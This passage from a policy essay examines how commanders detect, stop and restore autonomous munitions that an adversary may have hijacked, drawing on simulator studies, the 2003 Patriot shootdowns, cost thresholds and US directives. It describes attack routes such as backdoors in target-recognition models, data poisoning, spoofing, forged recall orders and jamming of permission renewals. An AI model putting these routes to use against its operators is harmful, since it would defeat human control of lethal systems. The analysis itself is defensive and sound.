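These experiments give little direct evidence on whether an operator will trust a machine again after a repair. The Arizona State hijack came at the end of the last mission, so no team flew with the pilot afterwards. At Duke, operators had to send hijacked drones home but did not have to decide when the drones were fit to fly again.

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* examined a different kind of failure. People lost trust in an AI teammate that acted unethically, but by the third mission their trust was back at the level of the first. In the Arizona State experiment, trust in the pilot fell between the fourth mission and the tenth, in both strong and weak teams. Weak teams trusted the pilot least, and both weak and middling teams also had less trust in their human teammates. The pilot kept failing throughout those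 missions, so a steady loss of trust may have been reasonable. The second questionnaire came after the hijack and all the other failures, so its results do not show how much the hijack contributed.

Doubt about one machine does not always spread to others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which experienced pilots monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust. But this tolerance would be a mistake if the drones shared software and an adversary had hijacked one of them.

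A false alarm gives an operator reason to reconsider both the vehicle and the detector. The Virginia officers handled false alerts well, which suggests that one false alert need not make an operator lose confidence in a sound vehicle. Her confidence in the detector may suffer more, as it did among the weapon operators who stopped reacting to a warning that was always red.

An operator has good reason to find it harder to trust a vehicle again after a takeover than after a mechanical fault. Each successful mission after a mechanical repair is evidence that the repair worked, but successful missions after a takeover are much weaker evidence, because an adversary who still has access may be waiting to use it. Some methods of restoring trust do not depend on evidence. McNeese and colleagues cite work by de Visser and colleagues in which human-like cues made people more likely to trust a machine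 again after it had failed them. Such cues would be dangerous in a weapon, because a compromised machine can produce them, an apology for example, as convincingly as a repaired one.

Trust is hard to measure while it changes. Bhatti (2021) points out that questionnaires record trust only after the fact or at one moment, and tests an alternative based on how often people send a teammate information before being asked. Such a measure could show whether trust falls when an attack happens and how many missions it takes to recover.

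Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly studied related questions. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) tested student pilots with varying flight experience in three simulated spoofing attacks, and called the lack of research on the people at the controls a significant gap. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied when people rely on or resist AI security tools. The University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors* describes a project, begun with the US Army in 2025, to design displays that help operators of autonomous ground vehicles diagnose attacks on the vehicles' perception.

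### From the simulator to combat

The exact percentages from these experiments are too uncertain to use in military planning, because the samples are small and each Arizona State team faced the hijack only once. If 11 of the 22 teams had recovered, for example, the true recovery rate for similar teams could plausibly have been from about 30 to 70 per cent.

People probably performed better in the simulators than they would in combat. The Duke participants knew that hijacks would happen, received a warning each time and had a camera picture that no attacker could falsify. A munition beyond radio range sends no picture. An operator in a war may go months without a real takeover, and she will be tired and under threat. The longest session at Duke was 18 minutes, and the researchers already saw signs of fatigue in the second session.

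Other features had the opposite effect. Most participants at Duke and Arizona State were novices on an unfamiliar system, with nothing at stake beyond a score or an hourly payment. Professional operators would know how their drone normally flies, but the Air Force officers still relied too heavily on the system in about a fifth of their responses when an attack came without an alert.

The broader patterns are more likely than the numbers to apply to real missions. People judge a suspect vehicle better when they have an independent cue about where to look, and time pressure makes the comparison harder. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report on the Virginia drone experiment with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology, warns that a gap between simulated and real missions may be unavoidable, and that researchers risk invalidating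 their findings if they don't control how immersive, interactive and complex the simulation is.

Simulator experiments also leave out what operators hear about a drone from other people. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee judged that trust depends partly on reputation and on informal talk, including gossip. An operator in a deployed unit who hears that the enemy hijacked a drone of the same model last week may refuse to rely on hers before it has done anything odd.

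The U.S. Marine Corps describes an experiment at Camp Lejeune in which researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School had a small ground robot help Marines clear rooms, one of the most dangerous tasks in urban fighting. In a similar field trial, researchers could stage a takeover without warning, using an unarmed robot and a safety controller. They could then bring the same robot back the next day, tell the Marines that engineers had repaired it, and see whether anyone would follow it into a room.

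## Commanders who doubt their own weapons

An operator who distrusts a robot can refuse to follow it into a room, but a commander has to decide whether anyone uses it, and often whether anyone uses any weapon of the same type. There is little public evidence of how commanders decide this when they suspect a takeover. The closest well-documented case is the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The batteries had misidentified the aircraft as enemy missiles, and nobody had taken them over. The case therefore doesn't show how to detect an adversary, but it shows what commanders do with an automated weapon they no longer trust.

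### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more things to mistake for a missile.

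In Iraq, Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days and probably stopped them all. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft by mistake. That is a low error rate per sortie, but because real missiles were so rare, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

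On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed without warning the aircrew. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about other traffic in the area. The Army had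 also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Some soldiers had doubted Patriot before the war began. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who travelled with a Patriot battalion, describes radar screens in Kuwait that showed friendly aircraft as missiles, and missiles that did not exist. An employee of the manufacturer once burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy jet. A battery in Jordan had seen false missiles too, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. An officer in the battalion reported the problem daily to higher command, but Riggs saw no change in the rules for opening fire.

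### The standby order

Commanders restricted Patriot only after the Tornado was lost. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Patriot still tracked and selected targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper, does not mention the standby order. It says the Army opened an investigation but let Patriot keep operating automatically under supervision, because the threat had not changed and the risk of another incident seemed low. This is compatible with Hawley's account, which also says the automatic mode stayed on. But neither the British inquiry's summary nor the Defense Science Board's mentions any restriction after the Tornado was shot down, so the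 evidence for the standby order comes mainly from Hawley.

On 2 April, the Patriot system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to a Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported a missile to the command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. A second battery then detected the track and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the other units more confident. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake.

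Accounts differ on whether anyone then ordered a launch. Hawley says the officer in charge at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs's unnamed sources also describe an order to ready the launchers that led to an automated launch. But according to The Washington Post, the Central Command summary says the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found violations of launch procedures, but the summary did not explain the violations.

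If the command centre did order the launch, people took the second look that commanders wanted and made the same mistake as the machine. On Hawley's account, there was no second look, because readying a launcher now meant firing it, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had added a human decision, but at a point where the person making it could misunderstand what he was deciding.

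Montgomery found that operators of the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships in a similar way, also distrusted it, partly because its radar could show contacts that did not exist. The Navy blocks launches more deliberately, with a keyed switch. Crews also program Aegis to wait for a person's permission, so turning the key should not be enough to fire a missile.

Human permission does not prevent every mistake either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Montgomery points out that the ship's computer had correctly recorded a civilian identification signal and a steady climb. The crew, who were fighting Iranian speedboats, mistook the airliner for a fighter.

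### After the F/A-18

The response to White's death was much stricter. Army Patriot units operated under Air Force control, and the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed permission for each shot, which would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley says this in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Montgomery describes a milder restriction, an instruction not to use fully automatic modes.

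Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Iraq launched no more missiles for it to intercept, which Hawley attributes to luck, so the outcome does not show whether the Air Force made the right choice. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot's shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

Some soldiers had already stopped trusting the system. On the night White died, according to Riggs's sources, another battery's radar also showed his companion's F/A-18 as a missile. That battery was about 100 miles further back and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White's aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the command post and was allowed to fire on its own, but its officers did not trust the display enough to do so. The fifteen tracks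 were probably friendly aircraft.

These details are hard to check because the battalion's data recorders were not working. If the battery still had authority to fire, the Air Force's restriction must have come later, or applied less widely than Hawley suggests. The officers seem to have been right not to shoot, but if the missiles had been real, their distrust could have led to many deaths.

Pilots had doubts about Patriot too. In his last e-mail home, White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 25 March (Bertuccelli, 2004, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*), an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it, and destroyed the radar. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy one. Nobody was hurt. Montgomery quotes a pilot who was relieved that one fewer radar could now target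 coalition aircraft. A commander who keeps a doubted weapon in service therefore also has to consider how friendly forces nearby will react to it.

### How much doubt justifies stopping

A commander who suspects a takeover has to weigh the cost of each possible mistake. Let L1 be the cost of losing a sound weapon, L2 the cost of leaving a compromised one active, and p the chance that an adversary has taken over. Then

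expected cost of disabling it = (1 − p) × L1

expected cost of leaving it active = p × L2

Disabling the weapon has the lower expected cost when

p > L1 ÷ (L1 + L2)

If L2 is 50 times L1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. If L2 is 10 times L1, it is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent. In the earlier example of 100,000 sorties, the chance of takeover after an alarm was 4.7 per cent. That alarm would justify disabling the weapon at the first threshold but not the second.

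Nobody can measure L1 and L2 exactly, but a rough comparison may be enough. At 4.7 per cent, the two expected costs are equal when L2 is about 20 times L1. The commander only has to judge whether a compromised weapon would do more than 20 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. The answer may well be no for a munition over open sea, but it is probably yes if the same munition is circling near a crowded town.

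She can also withdraw only the permission to strike. Suppose that L2 is 10 times L1. If the munition is sound, this restriction costs a fifth of L1. If it is compromised, it can still send false pictures or crash into something, at a cost of twice L1. With L1 set at 1, the expected costs after the 4.7 per cent alarm are:

| Choice | Cost if sound | Cost if compromised | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
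| Leave active | 0 | 10 | 0.47 |
| Withdraw permission to strike | 0.2 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Disable | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

With these figures, the restriction is the best choice whenever the chance of takeover is between about 2.4 and 29 per cent. But its value depends on how much harm it prevents. On Hawley's account, the standby order of 2003 prevented mistaken shots only until somebody readied a launcher, though it must have looked like a small sacrifice that would prevent most of them. Similarly, withdrawing a munition's permission to strike is of little use if the adversary controls the software that enforces the withdrawal.

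### One takeover in a fleet

When munitions share software, a confirmed takeover of one is evidence about all of them. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an adversary has found a flaw in the shared software. If he has, he has taken over each munition with a probability of 30 per cent. If he has not, he can take over a munition only by some individual means, such as tampering with it in a warehouse, and the chance for each is 1 in 10,000. The chance that any particular munition is compromised is then

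0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.6%

Now an inspection confirms that one munition has been taken over. The probability of the shared flaw rises from 2 per cent to about 98 per cent. The chance that any other given munition has been taken over rises to about 30 per cent, well above both thresholds in the earlier example, although none of the others has done anything odd.

How much the risk to other munitions rises depends on how the adversary got in. A backdoor in a recognition model threatens every munition that carries it, while a spoofer with one transmitter threatens only those within range. A signing key stolen from one munition may be useless against the rest. A commander who grounds the fleet before she knows how the adversary got in may ground many weapons the adversary cannot reach.

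Further inspections can bring the probability down again. If engineers inspect ten more munitions with a reliable test and find them all sound, the chance that each remaining one is compromised falls to about 19 per cent. After twenty sound munitions, it is about 1.4 per cent. These figures assume the adversary would have compromised munitions at random. If he chose only those bound for one part of the front, inspecting twenty from a depot elsewhere would prove much less.

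Grounding a fleet can also do more harm than losing the same munitions one at a time. If a commander disables one munition out of two hundred, another can take its place. If she disables them all, there may be nothing left to do the job. Suppose this makes the loss from disabling each sound munition five times as great, while the loss from leaving a compromised one active stays at ten times the original L1. The threshold rises to 5 ÷ 15, or about 33 per cent, so a 30 per cent chance of takeover no longer quite justifies grounding the fleet. However, an adversary who can use many compromised munitions at once may also do more harm than he could by using them one at a time, which would lower the threshold again.

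### Weapons with no substitute

Such calculations may make little difference in war, because commanders will keep using a doubted weapon if they have nothing to replace it. Patriot provides some support for this. It was the Army's only operational ground-based defence against air and missile attack in a theatre of war, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Intelligence briefings had warned of missiles with chemical warheads, and Army commanders credited Patriot with protecting 4,000 soldiers from the first missile it shot down. This helps explain why they left the automatic mode on after Patriot shot down the Tornado.

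But there was still no substitute when the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire less than two weeks later, and Iraq could have launched another missile at any time. The lack of a substitute seems to have raised the limit on how much doubt commanders would tolerate, as a higher L1 does in the formula, but not to have removed it.

The decision may also have depended on who would suffer from each mistake. If a missile got through, it would probably hit troops on the ground, while mistaken shots killed aircrew. The Air Force, which was responsible for air operations, may have given more weight to the risk to aircraft. An Army commander with the same evidence might have left Patriot active. Hawley does not say which commanders gave the earlier standby order, so it is unclear whether the change came about because of new evidence or because a different organisation made the decision.

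Patriot stayed in service after the second shootdown. The Defense Science Board expected it to remain the main US air and missile defence well into the future, and recommended giving operators more control. The U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to hardware, software and procedures, including satellite radio to connect battalions with higher headquarters. Hawley says that crews now learn to question the system's classifications, but that their training is still too short and mistakes like those of 2003 still occur in tests.

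These remedies suit a weapon that makes mistakes, because better criteria for recognising missiles should mean fewer misidentified aircraft. They would do less against a takeover, because an adversary can change methods in response.

### Doubt as the adversary's aim

American commanders turned against Patriot without Iraq doing anything to cause it. An adversary who could provoke the same reaction deliberately might gain more from that than from using one captured munition in battle. If he openly misuses one munition from a stock of 200 and the owner grounds the rest, he has put 199 weapons out of service that he may never have been able to reach.

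The fleet calculation must therefore account for what the adversary wants the owner to see. An adversary with access to the whole class has good reason to hide it, while one who has captured a single munition may want to display it. Suppose that an adversary who had found the shared flaw would reveal a takeover only one time in a hundred, and that an adversary who had not found it would always do so. A revealed takeover would then imply about an 11 per cent chance of takeover for each of the other munitions, compared with 30 per cent if the owner had found the takeover through an inspection that the adversary could not influence. Because 11 per cent is still above the 9 per cent threshold, a conspicuous takeover could work as a bluff even against an owner who suspects a bluff.

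A claim alone is weaker evidence, because anyone can make one. After Iran's claim, the US Air Force kept flying its other RQ-170s, which was defensible if it understood the loss as well as it said. A claim that included secret details of the weapon's software would be harder to dismiss, though an adversary might have got those details from wreckage or a stolen document.

The same problem arises in nuclear command, where doubt could affect much larger decisions. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that cyber operations against nuclear command and control could cause organisational breakdown and confused decisions. Schneider (2026), in a paper on how network structure affects nuclear escalation, considers both attacks that exploit trust and the dangers of centralised and complex networks. An adversary may need to damage very little if leaders stop trusting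 their warning systems or doubt that their orders will arrive.

### A war game about doubtful nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players to study how leaders act when they doubt their own weapons. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command systems had a cyber weakness, and some learned that they had an exploit, a means of attacking the enemy's systems. The game was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers compared teams in different conditions but had less control than in a full experiment.

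It belongs to a series that researchers designed to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability, according to the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts players in groups of four to six, gives them roles such as head of state and minister of finance, and has them discuss what to do in a crisis.

The researchers tested three hypotheses. The first was that uncertainty about technology might make leaders strike first, for fear of losing the ability to strike later. The second was that uncertainty might make them more cautious. The third was that the danger might come from certainty, because leaders who trusted their technology would attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

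Fear of a cyber weakness gave teams no immediate incentive to strike first. Schneider and colleagues saw a greater danger in overconfidence, because teams with an exploit had an incentive to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. A secondary danger was that a weakness in their own systems encouraged teams to automate nuclear launches or delegate them in advance, which could lead to an accidental launch.

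The pressure towards automation is the opposite of what happened with Patriot, where commanders took authority away from the machine. The difference probably comes from what people doubted. Patriot's commanders doubted the weapon's judgement, so they wanted a person to approve each shot. A leader who doubts the command network fears that an order will not get through, and can avoid that problem by giving authority to a person or machine that can act without the order.

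The owner of a loitering munition could doubt both its command link and its target recognition at once. If an adversary keeps disrupting the link, the owner may let munitions strike without an operator's confirmation. This would help an adversary who has also put a backdoor in the target recognition, because no operator would question the choice of target. A commander should therefore be especially careful about granting more autonomy in response to an attack on the link.

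There are several reasons not to apply the game's results directly to such a commander. The game's organisers told teams about the weakness, while she would have to infer it from an alarm or a strange turn. Teams also had time to discuss what to do, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Players know that no real city will be destroyed and that they will not have to live with a launch system they have just automated. Because nuclear war is so terrible, a team might also refuse to strike first in circumstances where it would readily disable or use a single munition.

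The 580 players also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the members of a team decide together. In groups of four to six, they would make only about 100 to 145 teams. If 30 teams had a particular weakness and none of them struck first, the true first-strike rate for similar teams could still be as high as about 10 per cent, which would be alarming in a real nuclear crisis.

Later games have covered artificial intelligence, but not this choice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations in early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI, and found no observable effect on the players' strategy. Players were uncertain about the rival's AI, not their own. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental games on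 AI and nuclear decisions, and mentions a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command. No published game seems to put players in command of autonomous weapons that an adversary may have taken over.

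## Rules for stopping a doubted weapon and returning it to service

The commanders who restricted Patriot in 2003 had to decide how to do it in the middle of a war. Written rules can settle some of these decisions earlier, while engineers are still designing and testing a weapon. The US rules cover keeping an adversary out in some detail, but they cover stopping a weapon more briefly and hardly address when to trust it again.

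### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the 2023 version of the directive, weapons must have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that an unintended strike or outside interference could cause. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Testers must check that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, and must repeat their cyber tests during development. When engineers later change the weapon, testers must confirm that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature.

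The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete each engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This limit is useful on a sound weapon, but the weapon's own software usually enforces it, and an adversary may have altered that software.

For weapons that use AI, the Department of Defense also requires the ability to disengage or deactivate "deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A hijacked munition shows no such behavior while its captor waits for a better moment to use it. The directive also doesn't specify whether deactivation has to work without a communications link.

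The Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons required them to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises the deletion of several references to loss of control, and notes that the United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international meetings.

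One advantage of the newer phrase is that it clearly covers takeovers in which an adversary controls only part of a weapon. But the 2023 directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An adversary who makes a munition overlook his tanks causes no unintended engagement, so this case falls outside the directive's main concern.

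The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. If a captured reconnaissance drone sends false pictures to an armed drone, the directive therefore covers only the armed drone.

### Whether the directive has been revised

The department does not appear to have revised the directive in 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, written after the presidential memorandum of June 2026, dates the last update to January 2023. The memorandum's 90-day deadline for a new version fell on 3 September 2026. In late July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

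The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It suggests contract clauses as one way to do this, but these would restrain a supplier, not an enemy. It also defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery from adversarial attacks, but its public text never uses the term again. A classified annex was due within the same 90 days.

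Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter about the update that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. He reasoned that an incident could lead another country to restrict US access to bases or airspace.

### What testers have to try

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) gives procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must include data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test a model) and evasion (deceiving the finished model). The manual also gives testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which would help them look for a backdoor.

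Testers must withhold some test data so that developers cannot tune a model to pass, but this data will expose a backdoor only if it happens to contain the backdoor's trigger.

The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. In GAO's review, operators often missed intruders even when software had flagged them. A test team could meet the requirement by staging a takeover without warning the operators, though the manual does not specify this method.

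After a system enters service, testers must support monitoring, such as automatic alerts and shutdowns, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if the adversary got in through the latest update, but if the adversary used an older flaw, the earlier version probably has it too.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful actions), generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. A weapon that chose its manoeuvres with a model trained by reinforcement would still have to satisfy the directive, but the manual would give testers no procedures for that model. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the department has since issued a separate manual on cyber testing during development.

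### The international texts

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. The principles also keep people responsible for decisions to use weapons and call for a responsible chain of human command. A state could follow all eleven without deciding how it would detect a takeover, stop the weapon or return it to service.

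States agreed another text under the convention in September 2026. It is also non-binding, so neither text requires a state to build a means of recall or shutdown into its weapons. Just Security attributes the slow progress of these talks partly to disagreement over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

### Three ways to stop a munition

An owner can order a munition to return, have it disable itself, or give it permissions that expire unless somebody renews them. Each method depends on different parts of the weapon still working and gives an adversary something to attack.

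| Means of stopping | If the link is lost | If an adversary controls the flight software | How an adversary could turn it against the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall order | The order does not arrive | The software can ignore it | Forge orders with stolen keys |
| Shutdown by command | The order does not arrive | The software can ignore it | Forge orders with stolen keys |
| Shutdown by an onboard detector | Still works | Works only if the detector and switch are out of his reach | Set off the detector with false signals |
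| Expiry of permissions | Still works, but also stops sound munitions | Works only if the timer and switch are out of his reach | Jam the renewals |

Recall is the least wasteful choice when the munition turns out to be sound, because the owner can send it out again. If it is compromised, recall brings an armed weapon towards the owner's own troops. Choosing a recovery area away from people could reduce this danger, but false satellite signals could still lead the munition elsewhere.

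A munition can disable itself by landing, crashing or making its warhead safe. An onboard detector can trigger this without a communications link, but in the earlier example of 100,000 sorties, shutting down at every alarm would disable about twenty uncompromised munitions for every compromised one. Automatic shutdown makes more sense when the evidence is nearly conclusive or the shutdown is mild. A munition that makes its warhead safe can still fly home, but landing in enemy territory gives the enemy access to its software and perhaps its keys.

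Expiry lets the owner stop a munition without having to reach it, by no longer renewing its permission to strike. How long this takes depends on the length of each permission, which has to balance stopping a compromised munition quickly against keeping a sound one in service.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the owner sends a renewal every two minutes and that 30 per cent of the messages fail to arrive, each independently of the others. If permission lasts ten minutes, five renewals in a row have to fail before it expires:

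0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

Over a three-hour patrol, a sound munition would have about a 14 per cent chance of losing permission at least once. But a compromised one could keep striking for up to ten minutes after the owner stopped renewing permission, and at 30 m/s it could fly 18 km in that time. If permission lasted only four minutes, the distance would fall to 7.2 km, but two failed renewals in a row would end it, and a sound munition would lose permission five or six times on an average patrol. Under jamming, the failures would not be independent, and either munition could lose permission for as long as the jamming lasted.

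Expiry also doesn't stop a takeover that nobody suspects, because the owner will keep renewing. She could require fresh attestation evidence for each renewal, but this would catch only altered software.

For the last two rows of the table, the part that enforces the stop has to be separate from the software that might be compromised. The partitions on DARPA's helicopter are one way to do this. Separation matters more if a weapon can already do more than its owner allows. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission alone, but that an operator reportedly still makes the final decision to strike. If a weapon like this relies on a software setting to wait for the operator, an adversary who changes that setting could make it strike without approval, using abilities it already has.

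None of these methods fits easily with the memorandum's rule that no adversary may be able to disable an AI system. An enemy could steal a shutdown command, or use jamming to disarm munitions that rely on renewals. The owner can make both attacks harder, for example by giving each munition its own key so that one stolen key cannot stop the fleet. But she would need a link and keys that never fail to guarantee that she can always stop a weapon and an enemy never can.

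### How permissions might come back

A munition that loses its permissions because of jamming may still be sound, so its owner needs a way to restore them. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes that permissions shrink as soon as the evidence supporting them fails, and return only after the evidence has been good for some time.

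His example is a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation while smoke and decoys obscure its view. Its software correctly withdraws permission to strike. Then a clean position update arrives, the target track steadies for a few seconds and the link flickers back. If the software restores permission as soon as a reading crosses its threshold, an adversary who controls the interference can influence when the munition may fire.

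Readings that hover around a threshold could also make permission switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Engineers prevent a similar problem in thermostats by having the heating switch on at one temperature and off at a higher one. This gap is called hysteresis, and Oktenli wants an equivalent for weapons.

The proposal has four parts:

1. Designers define the evidence that each kind of action needs. Navigating might need only a reliable position, while striking might also need a confirmed target and a current message from the operator. Legal and operational reviewers would see these conditions before the weapon enters service.
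2. The loss of any mandatory evidence removes the permission at once. Restoring it takes evidence that lasts, comes from independent sources or includes fresh input from the operator, in whatever combination suits the mission.
3. A restored permission stays tied to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, navigation solution or model version changes before the strike, the munition needs permission again.
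4. Red teams attack the recovery rule as well as the sensors. They record the munition's permissions throughout a simulated attack and check whether pulsed interference or old evidence can restore them too soon.

Oktenli does not set a standard waiting time, because a defensive gun facing many missiles at once has less time to wait than a munition near civilians does.

Waiting for repeated good readings protects better against random errors than against spoofing. Suppose a disturbed sensor passes its check by chance one time in ten. If the rule requires six passes in a row and the errors are independent, the sensor will meet it by chance only one time in a million. But a spoofer who can produce one convincing reading can often produce six, so waiting alone will not stop him. A second source that he does not control, such as a camera, is more useful.

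Oktenli raises the objection that if jamming takes away a weapon's permission to strike, an enemy can create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. He replies that the enemy is already attacking navigation and communications, and that leaving a weapon with full permissions does not defeat the jamming and only lets the weapon strike on poor evidence. Designers should instead decide in advance what a jammed weapon may still do. It might keep tracking a target, relay data or move to another area, and it might still strike some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

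This reply is persuasive about the danger of striking on bad evidence, but it does not remove the sanctuary. If a munition needs outside confirmation before it can strike an enemy's tanks, they are safe for as long as the enemy can block that confirmation. Restoring permissions slowly may even make blocking easier. Suppose the enemy interferes for two seconds in every minute. A munition that recovers at once has permission for the other 58 seconds, but one that needs 60 uninterrupted seconds of good evidence never regains it. Designers would have to weigh this against the risk of restoring permission too early, and the balance will differ between a munition over a town and one over open sea.

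The rule also takes effect only when evidence visibly fails. If an adversary keeps every reading normal, as at Natanz, permissions never shrink and the recovery rule is never used. The proposal therefore suits jamming and crude spoofing better than a hidden takeover. It is one author's suggestion, and he reports no simulation or trial of it.

The directive is compatible with Oktenli's rule, since it already requires a weapon to break off or consult the operator when it cannot stay within its limits. But it does not specify what evidence is needed before a weapon regains a permission it has lost.

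### Returning a recovered weapon

After a confirmed takeover, good readings for a minute or a day are not enough to return a weapon to service. Before engineers reload the software on a recovered munition, they should copy what is stored on it, because reloading may erase evidence of how the adversary got in. The commander needs that evidence to decide how much of the fleet to ground.

The engineers can then reload the software from a trusted source, such as a copy kept offline. They have to reload the startup code too, since an adversary who has changed it could alter the new software as it loads. Reloading also restores any flaw in the approved copy, so the engineers may first have to fix the software or replace the recognition model. Even a fairly good repair may not be enough. If reloading removes the adversary nine times in ten, a 10 per cent chance of takeover remains, which is above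 the 9 per cent threshold for disabling a munition in the earlier example.

Published rules cover part of this step. The directive requires officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires later changes to be tested. The manual calls for the ability to return to an earlier version. Neither document requires that the restored copy come from a source the adversary could not have reached.

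The owner should install new keys after the new software, because an adversary who still controls the munition could read the keys as they arrive. If the munition shared keys with others, the owner has to replace those too, along with the ones at the ground stations. Once a ground station stops using the old keys, it can no longer recall munitions already in the air, but until then an adversary with those keys can send them orders. The directive and the manual do not discuss replacing keys, but both refer to the department's general cybersecurity rules, which may cover it.

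Engineers also have to examine the rest of the fleet, starting with munitions that share whatever the adversary exploited. The directive requires the armed services to monitor whether changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests of its resistance to interference. That requirement could justify retesting the whole class, but the directive has no procedure for inspecting other munitions after an adversary takes one over.

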